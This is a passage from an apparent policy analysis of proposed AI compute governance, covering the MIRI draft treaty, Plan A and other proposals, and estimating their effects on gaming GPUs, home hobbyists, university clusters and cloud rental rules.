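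In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to declare their AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and pause new training until 2030. People can keep using existing models. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, officials have accounted for every company with more than 0.001% (by then about 2,800 H100-equivalents) of the world's AI computing power.

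That is 175 times MIRI's cluster limit, so the first search would not cover a university with 100 H100s, though the university might not stay exempt. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments would move almost all AI chips, old and new, into licensed data centres. The university could then be renting computing time, much as it would under the MIRI draft.

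When training resumes, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability. Developers pause in 2035, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and work on safety before going further in 2040. The plan also steers developers towards bigger training runs and away from new algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot recall an algorithm that has leaked.

Plan A would make frontier developers publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments, whereas the MIRI draft would forbid publication on some topics. Under Plan A, anyone could buy time at the data centres where companies train new models and could run experiments on half-finished models, which only company staff can do today. The public could read a log of what researchers did there, but conversations with ordinary chatbots would stay private. Regulators could still ban particular algorithms,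 and companies could no longer train new open-weight models.

Alexander guesses in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) that the rules would raise the price of AI chips by a few percent. He compares them to American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which costs only $14 a month. But he adds that those rules cause missed prescriptions and "occasional crippling shortages". A small laboratory might mind the delays and paperwork more than the price.

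The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the plan's openness about research but objects that the plan has no real procedure for making decisions. This matters to scientists because somebody has to decide which algorithms to ban.

### Controls inside the chips

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that governments should prohibit some AI development, mainly runaway progress to superintelligence, but manage powerful general systems. In Chapter 8 of the book-length essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes relying heavily on security features built into AI chips. Many phones already have similar features, which block unapproved operating systems and make a stolen phone useless.

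An AI chip could report its location, or connect only to chips on an approved list. It could limit how fast a model runs. It could also require a new licence after a set amount of training or inference, so that an authority could turn a model off by withholding the licence.

These controls would affect bystanders very differently. A list of approved connections limits the size of a cluster without anyone inspecting what the owner computes. Expiring licences are more intrusive, since a hospital would need the authority's continued approval to run a diagnostic model. Older chips without such features would need some other rule.

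### Banning superintelligence but not data centres

ControlAI opposes a US-only ban on new data centres. Leahy and Alfour argue that companies would respond by moving abroad or spending the money on better algorithms. They cite an estimate that GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost about $43,000 to train, while an equivalent now costs about $73. Some of that fall presumably comes from cheaper chips. The international rules they prefer would take effect only once enough countries had joined, so no country would have to give up its data centres first.

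This would leave hardware unaffected for a while, but it could restrict open science. Leahy and Alfour say American companies have undermined national security by releasing open-source software and publishing key techniques. They point out that nobody would let Lockheed Martin publish critical details of the F-35 fighter jet. They don't explicitly propose a publication ban, but the "precursors" they want governments to regulate include techniques. Universities could therefore face more restrictions under ControlAI's approach than under Plan A.

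### Rules for frontier developers

Tegmark's safety standards apply to companies rather than to chips or research topics, so the burden on small developers would depend on which models need proof of safety. If a modest open-source model needed the same proof as a frontier system, few volunteers would be able to release one.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, would also regulate AI companies directly. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were no longer enough.

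Amodei's November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These rules would barely affect universities or owners of ordinary computers. Amodei has a stake in them, though, because a company as large as Anthropic can afford to comply more easily than a new competitor.

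The Plan A team has suggested American rules that could come before any treaty. In *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, the AI Futures Project describes its proposals as tentative. Hamamoto lists four options:

- A temporary pause on improving frontier models.
- Minimum shares of a company's computing power for outside customers (perhaps 70%) and for safety research that others can see (perhaps 25%).
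- A limit on which models may automate AI research, for example only those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A maximum level of risk, enforced by independent assessors.

The minimum shares could benefit other computer users. Together they would leave a company 5% of its computing power for everything else, including making its models more capable. Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September that leading laboratories use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and that cutting this to around 10% would slow the race and free capacity for customers. The Institute for Progress (IFP) similarly proposes incentives to move computing power and staff into new applications or safer research if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold.

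Carlsmith is less committed to any one set of rules. His essay distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which lets developers take the next step once it is safe enough. A system that can do both harms science less, because safety research continues and the restrictions can end. But it is harder to run, and Carlsmith expects that countries might have to share algorithms and other secrets to judge safety together. This sharing is one source of the centralisation he worries about.

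### The proposals side by side

The table leaves out Carlsmith, who compares kinds of restraint more than he proposes specific rules. A dash means the item is not one of the proposal's main tools.

| Proposal | Chips held | Training size | Research | Publication | Released weights | Monitoring of persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Monitored facilities for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, oversight from 10^22 | Ban or supervision for listed topics | Ban on listed topics | Old models stay in use, with limits on further training | Interviews with researchers |
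| Plan A | Declarations by large owners, then licensed data centres | Pause, then a rising ceiling on capability | Slower work on algorithms, possible bans on some | Compulsory for frontier developers | No new open-weight models | Public logs of work at frontier training sites |
| Aguirre | Location checks and approved connections | Licences for set amounts | – | – | – | – |
| ControlAI | International monitoring | Ban on superintelligence itself | Regulation of techniques that could lead to it | Criticism of openness, but no explicit ban | Criticism of open release, but no explicit ban | Criticism of companies for not requiring security clearances |
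| Tegmark | – | – | – | – | Proof of safety for powerful systems | – |
| Amodei | – | Government power to block risky runs | Wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | – | – | Evaluators inside laboratories |

### When other developers catch up

A rule that covers only a few large developers stops working once others can build equally capable AI, so a purely American rule could fail quickly. Alexander expected in mid-2026 that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, would match Anthropic's strongest models within 6 to 12 months. The Plan A team replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and benefit from leaked algorithms. That is plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to know.

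An agreement that binds China would leave smaller groups as the main problem. How long it would hold them back depends on how fast AI gets cheaper to build. Suppose a dangerous model needs R times as much computing power as an unregulated group can afford. If better methods cut the requirement by a factor of g each year, and a fixed budget buys h times as much computing each year, the group catches up after

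T = ln R / ln(g × h) years

Alexander says the price of chips per FLOP falls by 30% a year, which makes h about 1.43. With an illustrative gap of 1,000 times, the results are:

| Yearly improvement in methods (g) | Years to catch up if chips stop getting cheaper | Years to catch up if chip prices fall 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| 1.5 | 17.0 | 9.1 |
| 1.2 | 37.9 | 12.8 |

Proposals that don't restrict research belong in the top row of the table. MIRI's restrictions on research into algorithms and chips are meant to reach the bottom of the middle column. Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress, but its openness makes that harder. It very roughly estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed sites they couldn't leave. Plan A accepts the extra leakage because it considers bad regulation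 a bigger worry than secret projects, and it expects that outside experts would catch regulators' mistakes.

Supporters of narrower rules can answer that a delay of several years is worth having, especially if it places little burden on other people. Alexander concedes that an agreement like Plan A becomes impossible once academic hardware is enough to train dangerous AI. He thinks preventing that entirely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions", so the plan calls for finishing the safety work within a decade or two.

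Lifland has estimated how much the time might reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Hamamoto reports that Lifland puts the chance of avoiding one at 25% if companies keep racing, 45% with domestic regulation and measures such as export controls, and 72% under Plan A. On those figures, the domestic measures would remove about a quarter of the risk and Plan A nearly two thirds. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, and assumes a far higher risk than the 10% that Scher and colleagues start from.

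A narrower rule needs a stronger justification than milder side effects. With billions of lives at stake, a full halt could be worth a great deal of harm to science if it removed even slightly more risk than Plan A. Supporters of Plan A therefore need to show that it would work about as well as a halt, or that governments are much more likely to adopt it.

Plan A argues that its approach would probably work better than a halt. It says that even a well-run halt "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" (quoted in *Executive summary*, an unofficial guide to the plan), and that developers would then resume the race with less safety research behind them. But Plan A also expresses sympathy for a halt and says it might turn out better, partly because inexpert regulators would find it harder to botch.

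A weakness of Plan A is that it lets the world's stock of AI chips grow to 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, so a race could be very fast if the agreement broke down. To prevent this, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, putting each country's data centres within reach of the other's military. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them. Hospitals, businesses and scientists that relied on those data centres would lose them too.

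## Would chip limits reach personal computers?

The chip limits in the MIRI draft would not affect an ordinary gaming PC at first. They would affect some businesses that own many gaming PCs, because gaming cards reach the limit of 16 H100-equivalents far more cheaply than H100s do. Whether a stricter limit would one day cover a single PC depends mainly on how fast methods for training AI on small machines improve, and researchers disagree about that.

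### The limit in gaming cards

Scher and colleagues measure a cluster by its total processing performance (TPP), a metric from US export rules. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it does each second, times the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so the limit for a cluster, equal to 16 H100s, is 253,440.

NVIDIA advertises its current gaming cards by their speed at 4-bit arithmetic, and doubles the figure by assuming the card can skip half the numbers because they are zero. To get the TPP, we therefore halve the advertised speed and multiply by four, the number of bits. The RTX 5090, NVIDIA's top gaming card at the start of 2026, is advertised at 3,352 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 6,704, or 0.42 of an H100's.

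| Card | Launch price | H100-equivalents | Cards needed to exceed 16 | Cards needed to exceed 8 | Cost of exceeding 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | $1,999 | 0.42 | 38 | 19 | $76,000 |
| RTX 5080 | $999 | 0.23 | 71 | 36 | $71,000 |
| RTX 5070 | $549 | 0.12 | 129 | 65 | $71,000 |
| RTX 5060 | $299 | 0.08 | 207 | 104 | $62,000 |

Supporters argue that few people would notice the limit, since 16 H100s cost $500,000. Gaming cards with the same total computing power cost about a seventh of that.

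These numbers are open to some argument because the draft also defines an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. The RTX 5090 performs only about 210 trillion when it adds up the results as precisely as training usually requires, so by that measure it would take 76 cards to cross the threshold. Real training speeds fall in between. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer GPUs in 2025. At that ratio, 48 gaming cards match 16 H100s.

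A single graphics card would take a long time to reach any of the training limits. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP, the amount that triggers monitoring, in 7.3 days. One RTX 5090 would need about nine months of non-stop running, even at its theoretical top speed, and about 76 years to reach 10^24. Most hobbyists adapt existing models, which takes much less computation. Adjusting a model with 8 billion weights on 100 million word fragments uses about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, one two-thousandth of the monitoring threshold.

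Larger collections of gaming cards are a problem for a ban, though. At IAPS's ratio, about 390 cards could reach the forbidden 10^24 FLOP in three months, and they would cost under $800,000 at launch prices. A treaty that exempted gaming cards altogether would not prevent this.

### Cafés, studios and home racks

Under the draft, chips in the same location count together, even without fast links or a common task. It gives three H100 servers "residing in the same building" as one example of a covered cluster.

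A gaming café with 60 PCs, each with an RTX 5070, has about 7.5 H100-equivalents. That is less than half the limit, and just under the stricter limit of 8 that the draft mentions as a later possibility. An esports venue with 100 RTX 5080s has 23, which would put it over the limit. Its PCs would be poor at training a large model together over an ordinary office network, but the draft adds up their speeds regardless.

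A small rendering studio could exceed the threshold too. Ten machines with four RTX 5090s each, about $80,000 worth of cards, come to 17 H100-equivalents. The studio would have 120 days to move them to a declared facility, and its artists would then have to send large scene files there and fetch the finished images. The draft also asks governments to try to keep AI chips apart from other computers in these facilities, so the studio's storage might have to stay at the studio. Scher and colleagues concede that this separation isn't strictly necessary and may cause more inconvenience than it saves.

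Most hobbyists would stay under either limit. A rack of eight RTX 5090s has 3.4 H100-equivalents. Running 38 of these cards, or about 16 H100-equivalents, at full power takes about 22 kilowatts, as much as 15 American household circuits can supply continuously, so people are unlikely to cross the limit at home by accident.

The location rule produces odder results in large buildings, because it has no ownership requirement. On a literal reading, a student hall where 130 residents have RTX 5070s would count as a covered cluster. An office with 800 new laptops might count too, since the definition of AI chips includes NPUs, the small AI processors now common in laptops and phones. (An NPU that does 40 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 320.) The drafters surely don't intend this. They could require a common owner, but they have a reason to keep some location rule, since without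 one somebody could fill a warehouse with unconnected cards and wire them together later.

### Which chips count as AI chips

The definition of an AI chip may matter more to ordinary buyers than the number 16. The draft's definition covers GPUs in general, but Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory, which gaming cards don't have. They leave the precise definition to an unwritten annex.

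The draft has inspectors track every newly made AI chip until someone installs it in a declared cluster. If the annex classified gaming cards as AI chips, new ones would seem to have no way to reach shops. That can't be the intention, because the draft also allows unmonitored collections of chips below the limit. The two provisions conflict unless the annex exempts consumer cards.

Even with such an exemption, hobbyists who build powerful home servers from old data-centre parts would lose out. These parts become cheap when companies replace them. The draft treats broken and surplus AI chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction, and forbids anyone to salvage or resell the components without permission. That would end much of this second-hand trade.

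People in countries outside the treaty could lose more. Member countries would need authorisation to sell them any chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, even if it had nothing to do with AI. Chipmakers introduced that technology around 2011, so the rule would cover the main processor in practically every new phone and PC.

### What happened to gaming cards under export controls

US export controls have already restricted a gaming card by accident. The rules of October 2022 restricted sales to China of chips that were very fast and could exchange data quickly with other chips. NVIDIA responded by selling versions with slower links in China. A year later the US government stopped testing link speed and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), with a threshold of 4,800. The RTX 4090, then NVIDIA's best gaming card, had a TPP of about 5,285. NVIDIA soon offered Chinese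 gamers the RTX 4090 D, which has about a tenth fewer processing cores and falls just below the threshold.

This is close to what critics of a ban predict. Within about a year, a company sold products just inside a limit, regulators widened the definition, and the new definition covered consumer hardware. The harm to gamers was mild, however, since Chinese buyers got a slightly slower card and Americans lost nothing.

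According to IAPS, officials can also exempt a chip from the normal licensing requirement if its maker did not design or market it for data centres. IAPS advised keeping this distinction for now, because chip designers can find ways around any precise technical definition. It also advised refusing the exemption to future gaming cards that are highly suitable for large AI workloads. Owners therefore can't count on the exemption for consumer products lasting if those products become good enough at AI.

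Manufacturers are also blurring the distinction between consumer and AI hardware. PCWorld (2026) wrote in March that AMD had launched a graphics card for AI workstations and that Intel was reportedly about to do the same. Such cards go into desktop computers, but their makers sell them for AI work. A rule based on marketing would cover these cards but not gaming cards with similar chips.

### How fast would a safe limit shrink?

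A regulator who wants constant protection has to tighten the cluster limit as fast as methods improve. If they improve by a factor of g each year, the limit after t years is

16 / g^t H100-equivalents

At g = 3 it falls below one H100 during the third year. A single card worth c H100-equivalents reaches the limit after ln(16/c) / ln g years. The result depends very heavily on g:

| Yearly improvement in methods (g) | Years until one RTX 5090 exceeds the limit | Years until one RTX 5070 does |
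|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 27 |
| 1 (no improvement) | Never | Never |

Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimated it from past models. The paper found little evidence that better methods had changed how steeply performance improves with scale. If they haven't, a new method saves roughly the same share of computing on a small cluster as in a giant data centre, and the first row of the table applies to everybody.

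Gundlach and colleagues reached a very different conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They found that the biggest advances, such as the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, save far more computing power at large scale. Developers who kept increasing their computing power became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while small developers saw gains much closer to the ordinary improvement in hardware. They add that limits on computing power, including legal ones, might substantially slow the discovery of better methods. A cap would then need much less tightening than the threefold rate implies.

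*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the disagreement in two simple models. Let C be a model's capability, T the computing power used to train it and A the quality of the methods. The usual assumption is

C = A × T

Under this formula, doubling A doubles capability at any scale, so a regulator has to halve T to keep C where it was. The alternative, which the paper offers as an extreme case, is

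C = min(A, T) × T

Here better methods help only while A is smaller than T. If T has a fixed cap, they stop helping once A reaches it, so the cap never has to fall.

The paper accepts the finding that past progress favoured large scale, but suggests why this might not continue under a ban. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger systems. If the law stopped them from doing so, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that suit small systems.

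There is some evidence that such methods exist. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, participants train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as they can on eight H100s, half of MIRI's cluster limit. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, a summary of an analysis by the AI evaluation group METR, counts 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Within a year, contestants had cut the training time from 45 minutes to about three on the same hardware. Part of that speedup came from using the chips more fully, which a developer can do only once, and tricks tuned to one tiny model may not help with a useful one. Still, the speedup is evidence against the idea that small machines gain almost nothing from better methods.

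More recent measurements show AI progress speeding up but don't give a value for g. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Those measures track what models can do, regardless of training cost.

A faster fall in a model's prediction error, or loss, wouldn't give a value for g directly either. Researchers usually describe loss with a curve of the form

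loss = floor + k × (A × T)^(−α)

where the floor, k and α are constants fitted to data. To work out A, they would need to know how much computing power each model took, and the constants would have to stay the same. Suppose the loss of a company's largest models began to fall seven times faster. If A × T had been growing tenfold a year, it would now have to grow at least ten-million-fold a year, which is hard to believe. A change in the training data, or a method that made the curve steeper, would be a likelier explanation. Results from such large models would also say little about what anyone could do with 16 chips.

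A cautious regulator could therefore reasonably plan around the threefold rate, but it is a weak forecast for small clusters. The historical average is not enough evidence to show that a ban would reach gaming PCs within four years. Supporters who say it never would are relying on the research ban to keep g close to 1.

### Can a card be good at games and bad at training?

Gaming cards and AI chips do much the same arithmetic. Both have units that multiply matrices, the main operation in training AI, and games use these units to sharpen images and generate extra frames. The two differ more in memory and in the links between chips. Nvidia's H100 AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, while its RTX 5090 gaming card has 32, and the H100 can exchange data with neighbouring chips about seven times as fast.

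These differences matter because training takes a lot of memory, about 16 bytes per weight with common methods. A model with 10 billion weights needs about 160 gigabytes, which two H100s can just about hold. The same model would need five RTX 5090s, which would then spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

A manufacturer could widen the gap by, for example, reducing memory or slowing the links between cards. Less memory would hurt training most, but it would also hurt 3D artists and players of demanding games. The limit could also be undone, as IAPS cites reports that Chinese workshops already fit consumer GPUs with extra memory. Slower links would bother few gamers, since modern games run on a single card, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that restrict how many others they can connect to. But Epoch AI's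 *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* describes techniques that together cut the data exchanged during training by a factor of 100, and others that split a model among cards too small to hold it. As such methods improve, slow links will be less of an obstacle to training.

NVIDIA already slows AI training on its gaming cards. Training usually requires multiplying 16-bit numbers and adding up the results at higher precision. Gaming cards do this at half speed, while workstation cards with the same chip do it at full speed. NVIDIA imposes the limit to protect sales of its expensive products, and gamers hardly notice. This suggests that redesigning consumer chips to mildly limit training would be cheap, but the limit would become less effective as developers learn to train at lower precision.

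The boldest option is a card that detects AI training and slows itself down. NVIDIA tried something similar with cryptocurrency in February 2021, when it released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed, so that miners would leave the cards for gamers. Within weeks NVIDIA accidentally published a driver that removed the restriction. It built a tougher limiter into later cards, but by May 2022 mining software could bypass that too.

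Mining was also easier to limit because it is one fixed calculation with a recognisable pattern, whereas training consists largely of the same matrix multiplication that games use. A limiter strict enough to stop determined developers would probably have to control which programs the owner can run. Many hobbyists don't want a manufacturer or government deciding what their own computer may do, even if they never intend to train a model, and some already avoid NVIDIA because of the mining limiter.

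A redesign could probably make gaming cards several times worse at large-scale training without much harm to gamers. How useful that is depends on g, the rate at which training methods improve. A card that trains five times more slowly stays below a shrinking limit for an extra 18 months if methods improve threefold a year, and for almost nine extra years if they improve by 20% a year.

### Plan A's permits for consumer chips

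Plan A does not restrict consumer hardware at first. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander cites the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. No government could do that secretly. The largest training run so far on scattered machines reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips rather than consumer devices.

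Under the plan, people could own laptops without a licence, but governments would intervene if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to grow to about twice its current level. Alexander expects this in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, or sooner if advanced AI causes an economic boom. Governments could then introduce cap-and-trade, fixing the total computing power that manufacturers may sell and letting them trade permits for it. They could also require chips that can't train AI, or combine the two by capping sales of ordinary chips but not redesigned ones.

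The permits would work like a tax on buyers. Alexander says the tax would be brief, lasting until manufacturers had redesigned their chips, but doesn't estimate its size. If people buy 1% less for every 1% increase in price, for example, prices would have to rise 25% to hold sales a fifth below what they would otherwise have been. Buyers might get some of the money back, since Rodriguez and Cox report in a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum that the proceeds of Plan A's general cap-and-trade scheme for computing power would pay for a citizens' dividend.

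The trigger is weak because it is based only on hardware. If training methods became three times as efficient each year for three years, the share of the world's devices needed to train the same model would fall from 5–10% to 0.2–0.4%, even with no increase in production. Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress, but if that failed, governments would have to tighten the cap or introduce it earlier. Keeping the tax brief also depends on a successful redesign, and NVIDIA's experience with cryptocurrency miners suggests that this may be difficult.

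### The ban on better chips

The MIRI draft could affect consumers most through its research rules, even if they never own a covered cluster. It restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips, partly because an efficient data centre is easier to hide. It also restricts "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components".

That second category is hard to confine to AI, because phone chips and AI chips can share a production process. A technique for making smaller transistors improves phones, games consoles and AI chips alike. Inspectors may be able to tell a finished phone chip from an AI chip, as Scher and colleagues expect, but that doesn't help them separate the research behind the two. Officials could classify such research as controlled, which would let it continue under supervision. If they banned it, progress in most consumer electronics would slow.

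Total processing performance (TPP) rose by 27% between NVIDIA's last two top gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090, or about 11% a year. As a rough estimate, if that pace would otherwise have continued, a ten-year freeze would leave gamers with about a third of the performance they could have had, and a 30-year freeze would leave them with less than a twentieth. People would also miss out on longer battery life and lower electricity bills.

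A ban could also help PC buyers. PCWorld reported that manufacturers were shifting towards AI products, straining an already tight market for PC graphics cards, and that NVIDIA might not release a new consumer GPU in 2026. If a ban reduced demand for AI chips, factories would have more capacity to make gaming cards, and prices might fall. But people would still want chips to run existing models, so the benefit could be small.

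Some hobbyists would accept controls only on hardware too powerful for a normal wall socket. An American socket can run a PC with two RTX 5090s, or 0.85 H100-equivalents, and a limit that shrank threefold a year would fall below that in less than three years. Other hobbyists want the limit to rise with technology, so that home computers stay a fixed distance behind the best systems. Scher and colleagues would presumably reject this, because they argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total.

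### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement could be settled without new science. The drafters could write the missing annex and apply it to real products and premises, including the RTX 5090, a laptop with an NPU, a café and a student hall. Sales records could show how many businesses own gaming cards equivalent to more than 8 or 16 H100s. The claim that "very few individuals" own 16 H100s doesn't cover businesses.

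Engineers could test redesigned cards by building prototypes, measuring how much each change slows games and AI training, and paying hackers to try to defeat the restrictions. If nobody defeated them for several years, Plan A's promise of a brief tax would be much more believable.

The efficiency rate is harder to measure. Researchers would need to train models using methods from different years at many scales, from a single gaming card upwards, and compare how much computing each method needs to reach the same ability. They would also have to ask some teams to look only for methods that work on small machines, since past progress may reflect what developers were trying to do. Under the MIRI draft, finding such methods could count as restricted research, so this experiment would be much easier to run before a ban than after one.

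## Data centres, cloud services and university computing

Most home computers would fall below the chip limits in the MIRI draft, but many university computing centres would not. Scher and colleagues count every supercomputer as a covered cluster, so if the draft were read literally, inspectors would monitor even machines without GPUs, such as Japan's Fugaku.

### One university cluster under the MIRI rules

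An imaginary university has 64 H100s in eight servers, 200 servers without GPUs, and storage shared by all of them. Climate scientists and chemists each use 40% of the GPU time, and machine-learning groups use the other 20%. The GPUs cost about $2 million at 2025 prices and total four times the cluster limit.

The register would create little extra work. The university would have to supply the location, type, number, serial numbers and connections of its GPUs within 120 days, and the government would update the entry at least every 90 days. Most computing centres already keep a list of these details.

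The Technical Body would need 14 days' notice before a chip was moved, would have to approve the move, and could send inspectors to watch. It would normally approve transfers within member countries, so the main drawback would be delay, for example when a manufacturer has to replace a failed GPU. If three GPUs fail in a year and each failure puts an eight-GPU server out of action for 14 days, the cluster loses about 1.4% of its capacity.

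Inspection would cost far more, especially at small sites. The draft allows cameras, on-site inspectors, and sensors for power, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues think current technology would probably require continuous on-site monitoring, and they point to American nuclear plants, which each have two resident inspectors. Two inspectors at an assumed annual cost of $200,000 each would add $6,250 a year per GPU at the university, a fifth of the GPU's purchase price, but only $40 per GPU in a data centre with 10,000 GPUs.

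The university would therefore probably have to move its GPUs to a larger facility and use them remotely. The other servers and the storage might stay behind, because the draft discourages keeping AI chips alongside other computers. Bringing 100 terabytes of climate data back over a 10-gigabit link would take about 22 hours at full speed. Students would also lose the chance to learn to run such a machine. The Technical Body could choose lighter checks for clusters whose users are unlikely to do AI work, but that would help a weather service more than this university.

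Inspectors could ask users to declare what each job does, then rerun some jobs to check. Users would have to keep the exact code, inputs and software versions. Climate simulations are hard to repeat exactly because they are chaotic. If processors add numbers in a slightly different order, tiny rounding differences grow until the two runs produce different weather. Inspectors could compare short stretches, or require slower settings that make repeated runs identical. Repeating 5% of the work on the same cluster would take up about 5% of its users' computing time.

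Slowing the links between chips to prevent large-scale training would hurt climate scientists too. A climate model divides the globe into patches, and neighbouring patches exchange data at every time step. If a job spends a share f of its time exchanging data, and the links become s times slower, the job takes

(1 − f) + f × s

times as long, assuming the processors wait for the data. With f at 20% and links ten times slower, a ten-day simulation would take 28 days. A chemist who studies thousands of separate molecules, one per GPU, would hardly notice.

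Limits on numerical precision would harm machine-learning groups more than climate and chemistry groups. Climate and chemistry programs mostly use 64-bit or 32-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Blocking fast low-precision arithmetic would therefore not affect most simulations, though some newer methods compute 64-bit results from many low-precision operations. At a university with all three kinds of user, any single restriction would harm some of them.

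Training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Training a model with a billion weights on 20 billion word fragments takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or half an hour on the whole cluster at the training speed Scher and colleagues assume. But their definition of a training run includes large searches in which researchers train many versions of a model to find the best settings. Training a hundred versions of this model would take just over two days and exceed 10^22 FLOP in total.

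The group would then have to submit its code and data for review and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom could refuse. The draft sets no deadline for their decision. It also limits such runs to methods on an approved list, which is a serious problem for researchers whose job is to test new methods. Scientific models above 10^24 FLOP would need a special exemption.

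The harshest measure is switching the GPUs off, which the draft requires whenever the Technical Body decides it cannot verify their use well enough. The university would lose about 46,000 GPU-hours in a month without them. If it could find replacements to rent, they would cost about $115,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour.

### Identity checks and rented chips

Researchers without a cluster can rent one from a cloud company. US rules on who may rent are already changing, mainly because of concerns about China and cyberattacks.

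In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for cloud customers. The law firm Blank Rome compares them to the checks banks make in *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule Imposing Know Your Customer*. Cloud companies would also have to report foreigners who train large models that could help with cyberattacks, and the department could cut off particular foreign users or countries. In March 2025 AGORA, a database of AI rules, still listed the measure as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

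The proposal would affect small users too, since it covers free trials, according to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024). Companies would report only on foreign customers, but they would have to check every customer to find out who is foreign. Most students would fill in a form and perhaps wait a short time. Small cloud companies might struggle more, because the proposal includes audits, government approval of their checking procedures and criminal penalties, as Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* explains.

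Rules on remote access have gone further. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them in other countries.

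BIS narrowed that freedom on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H100-equivalents, or 47 times MIRI's cluster limit. Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

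No student would come near that threshold alone, but it applies to a total. If, as the wording suggests, the total includes all customers from those countries, a hundred small companies renting eight H100s each would exceed it. Operators would then have to find out where even a small customer's parent company is based.

The rule also affects some universities with no connection to China. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. A university in São Paulo would presumably have to wait for a licence, while a qualifying American company could supply its own data centre nearby without one.

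Congress may extend these powers through the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control the renting of chips. The November rule attaches the licence to the chips themselves, and Senator McCormick's office (2025) argued that BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January (Caixin, *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips*, 2026), and it was still moving through Congress in late July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026).

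The number of ordinary cloud services affected by the Remote Access Security Act would depend on its final wording. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* recommends a broader definition of cloud infrastructure than the Senate version contains. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) that the bill could significantly disrupt cloud companies' compliance work, which has relied on the old interpretation for nearly twenty years.

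The MIRI draft treaty would at first let people in non-member countries rent monitored chips in member countries. Scher and colleagues mention banning these rentals, and cutting off non-member countries' access to AI models, as possible further steps. Scientists in those countries would then lose access to the chips and models because their governments refused to join.

### Location checks, licences and usage records

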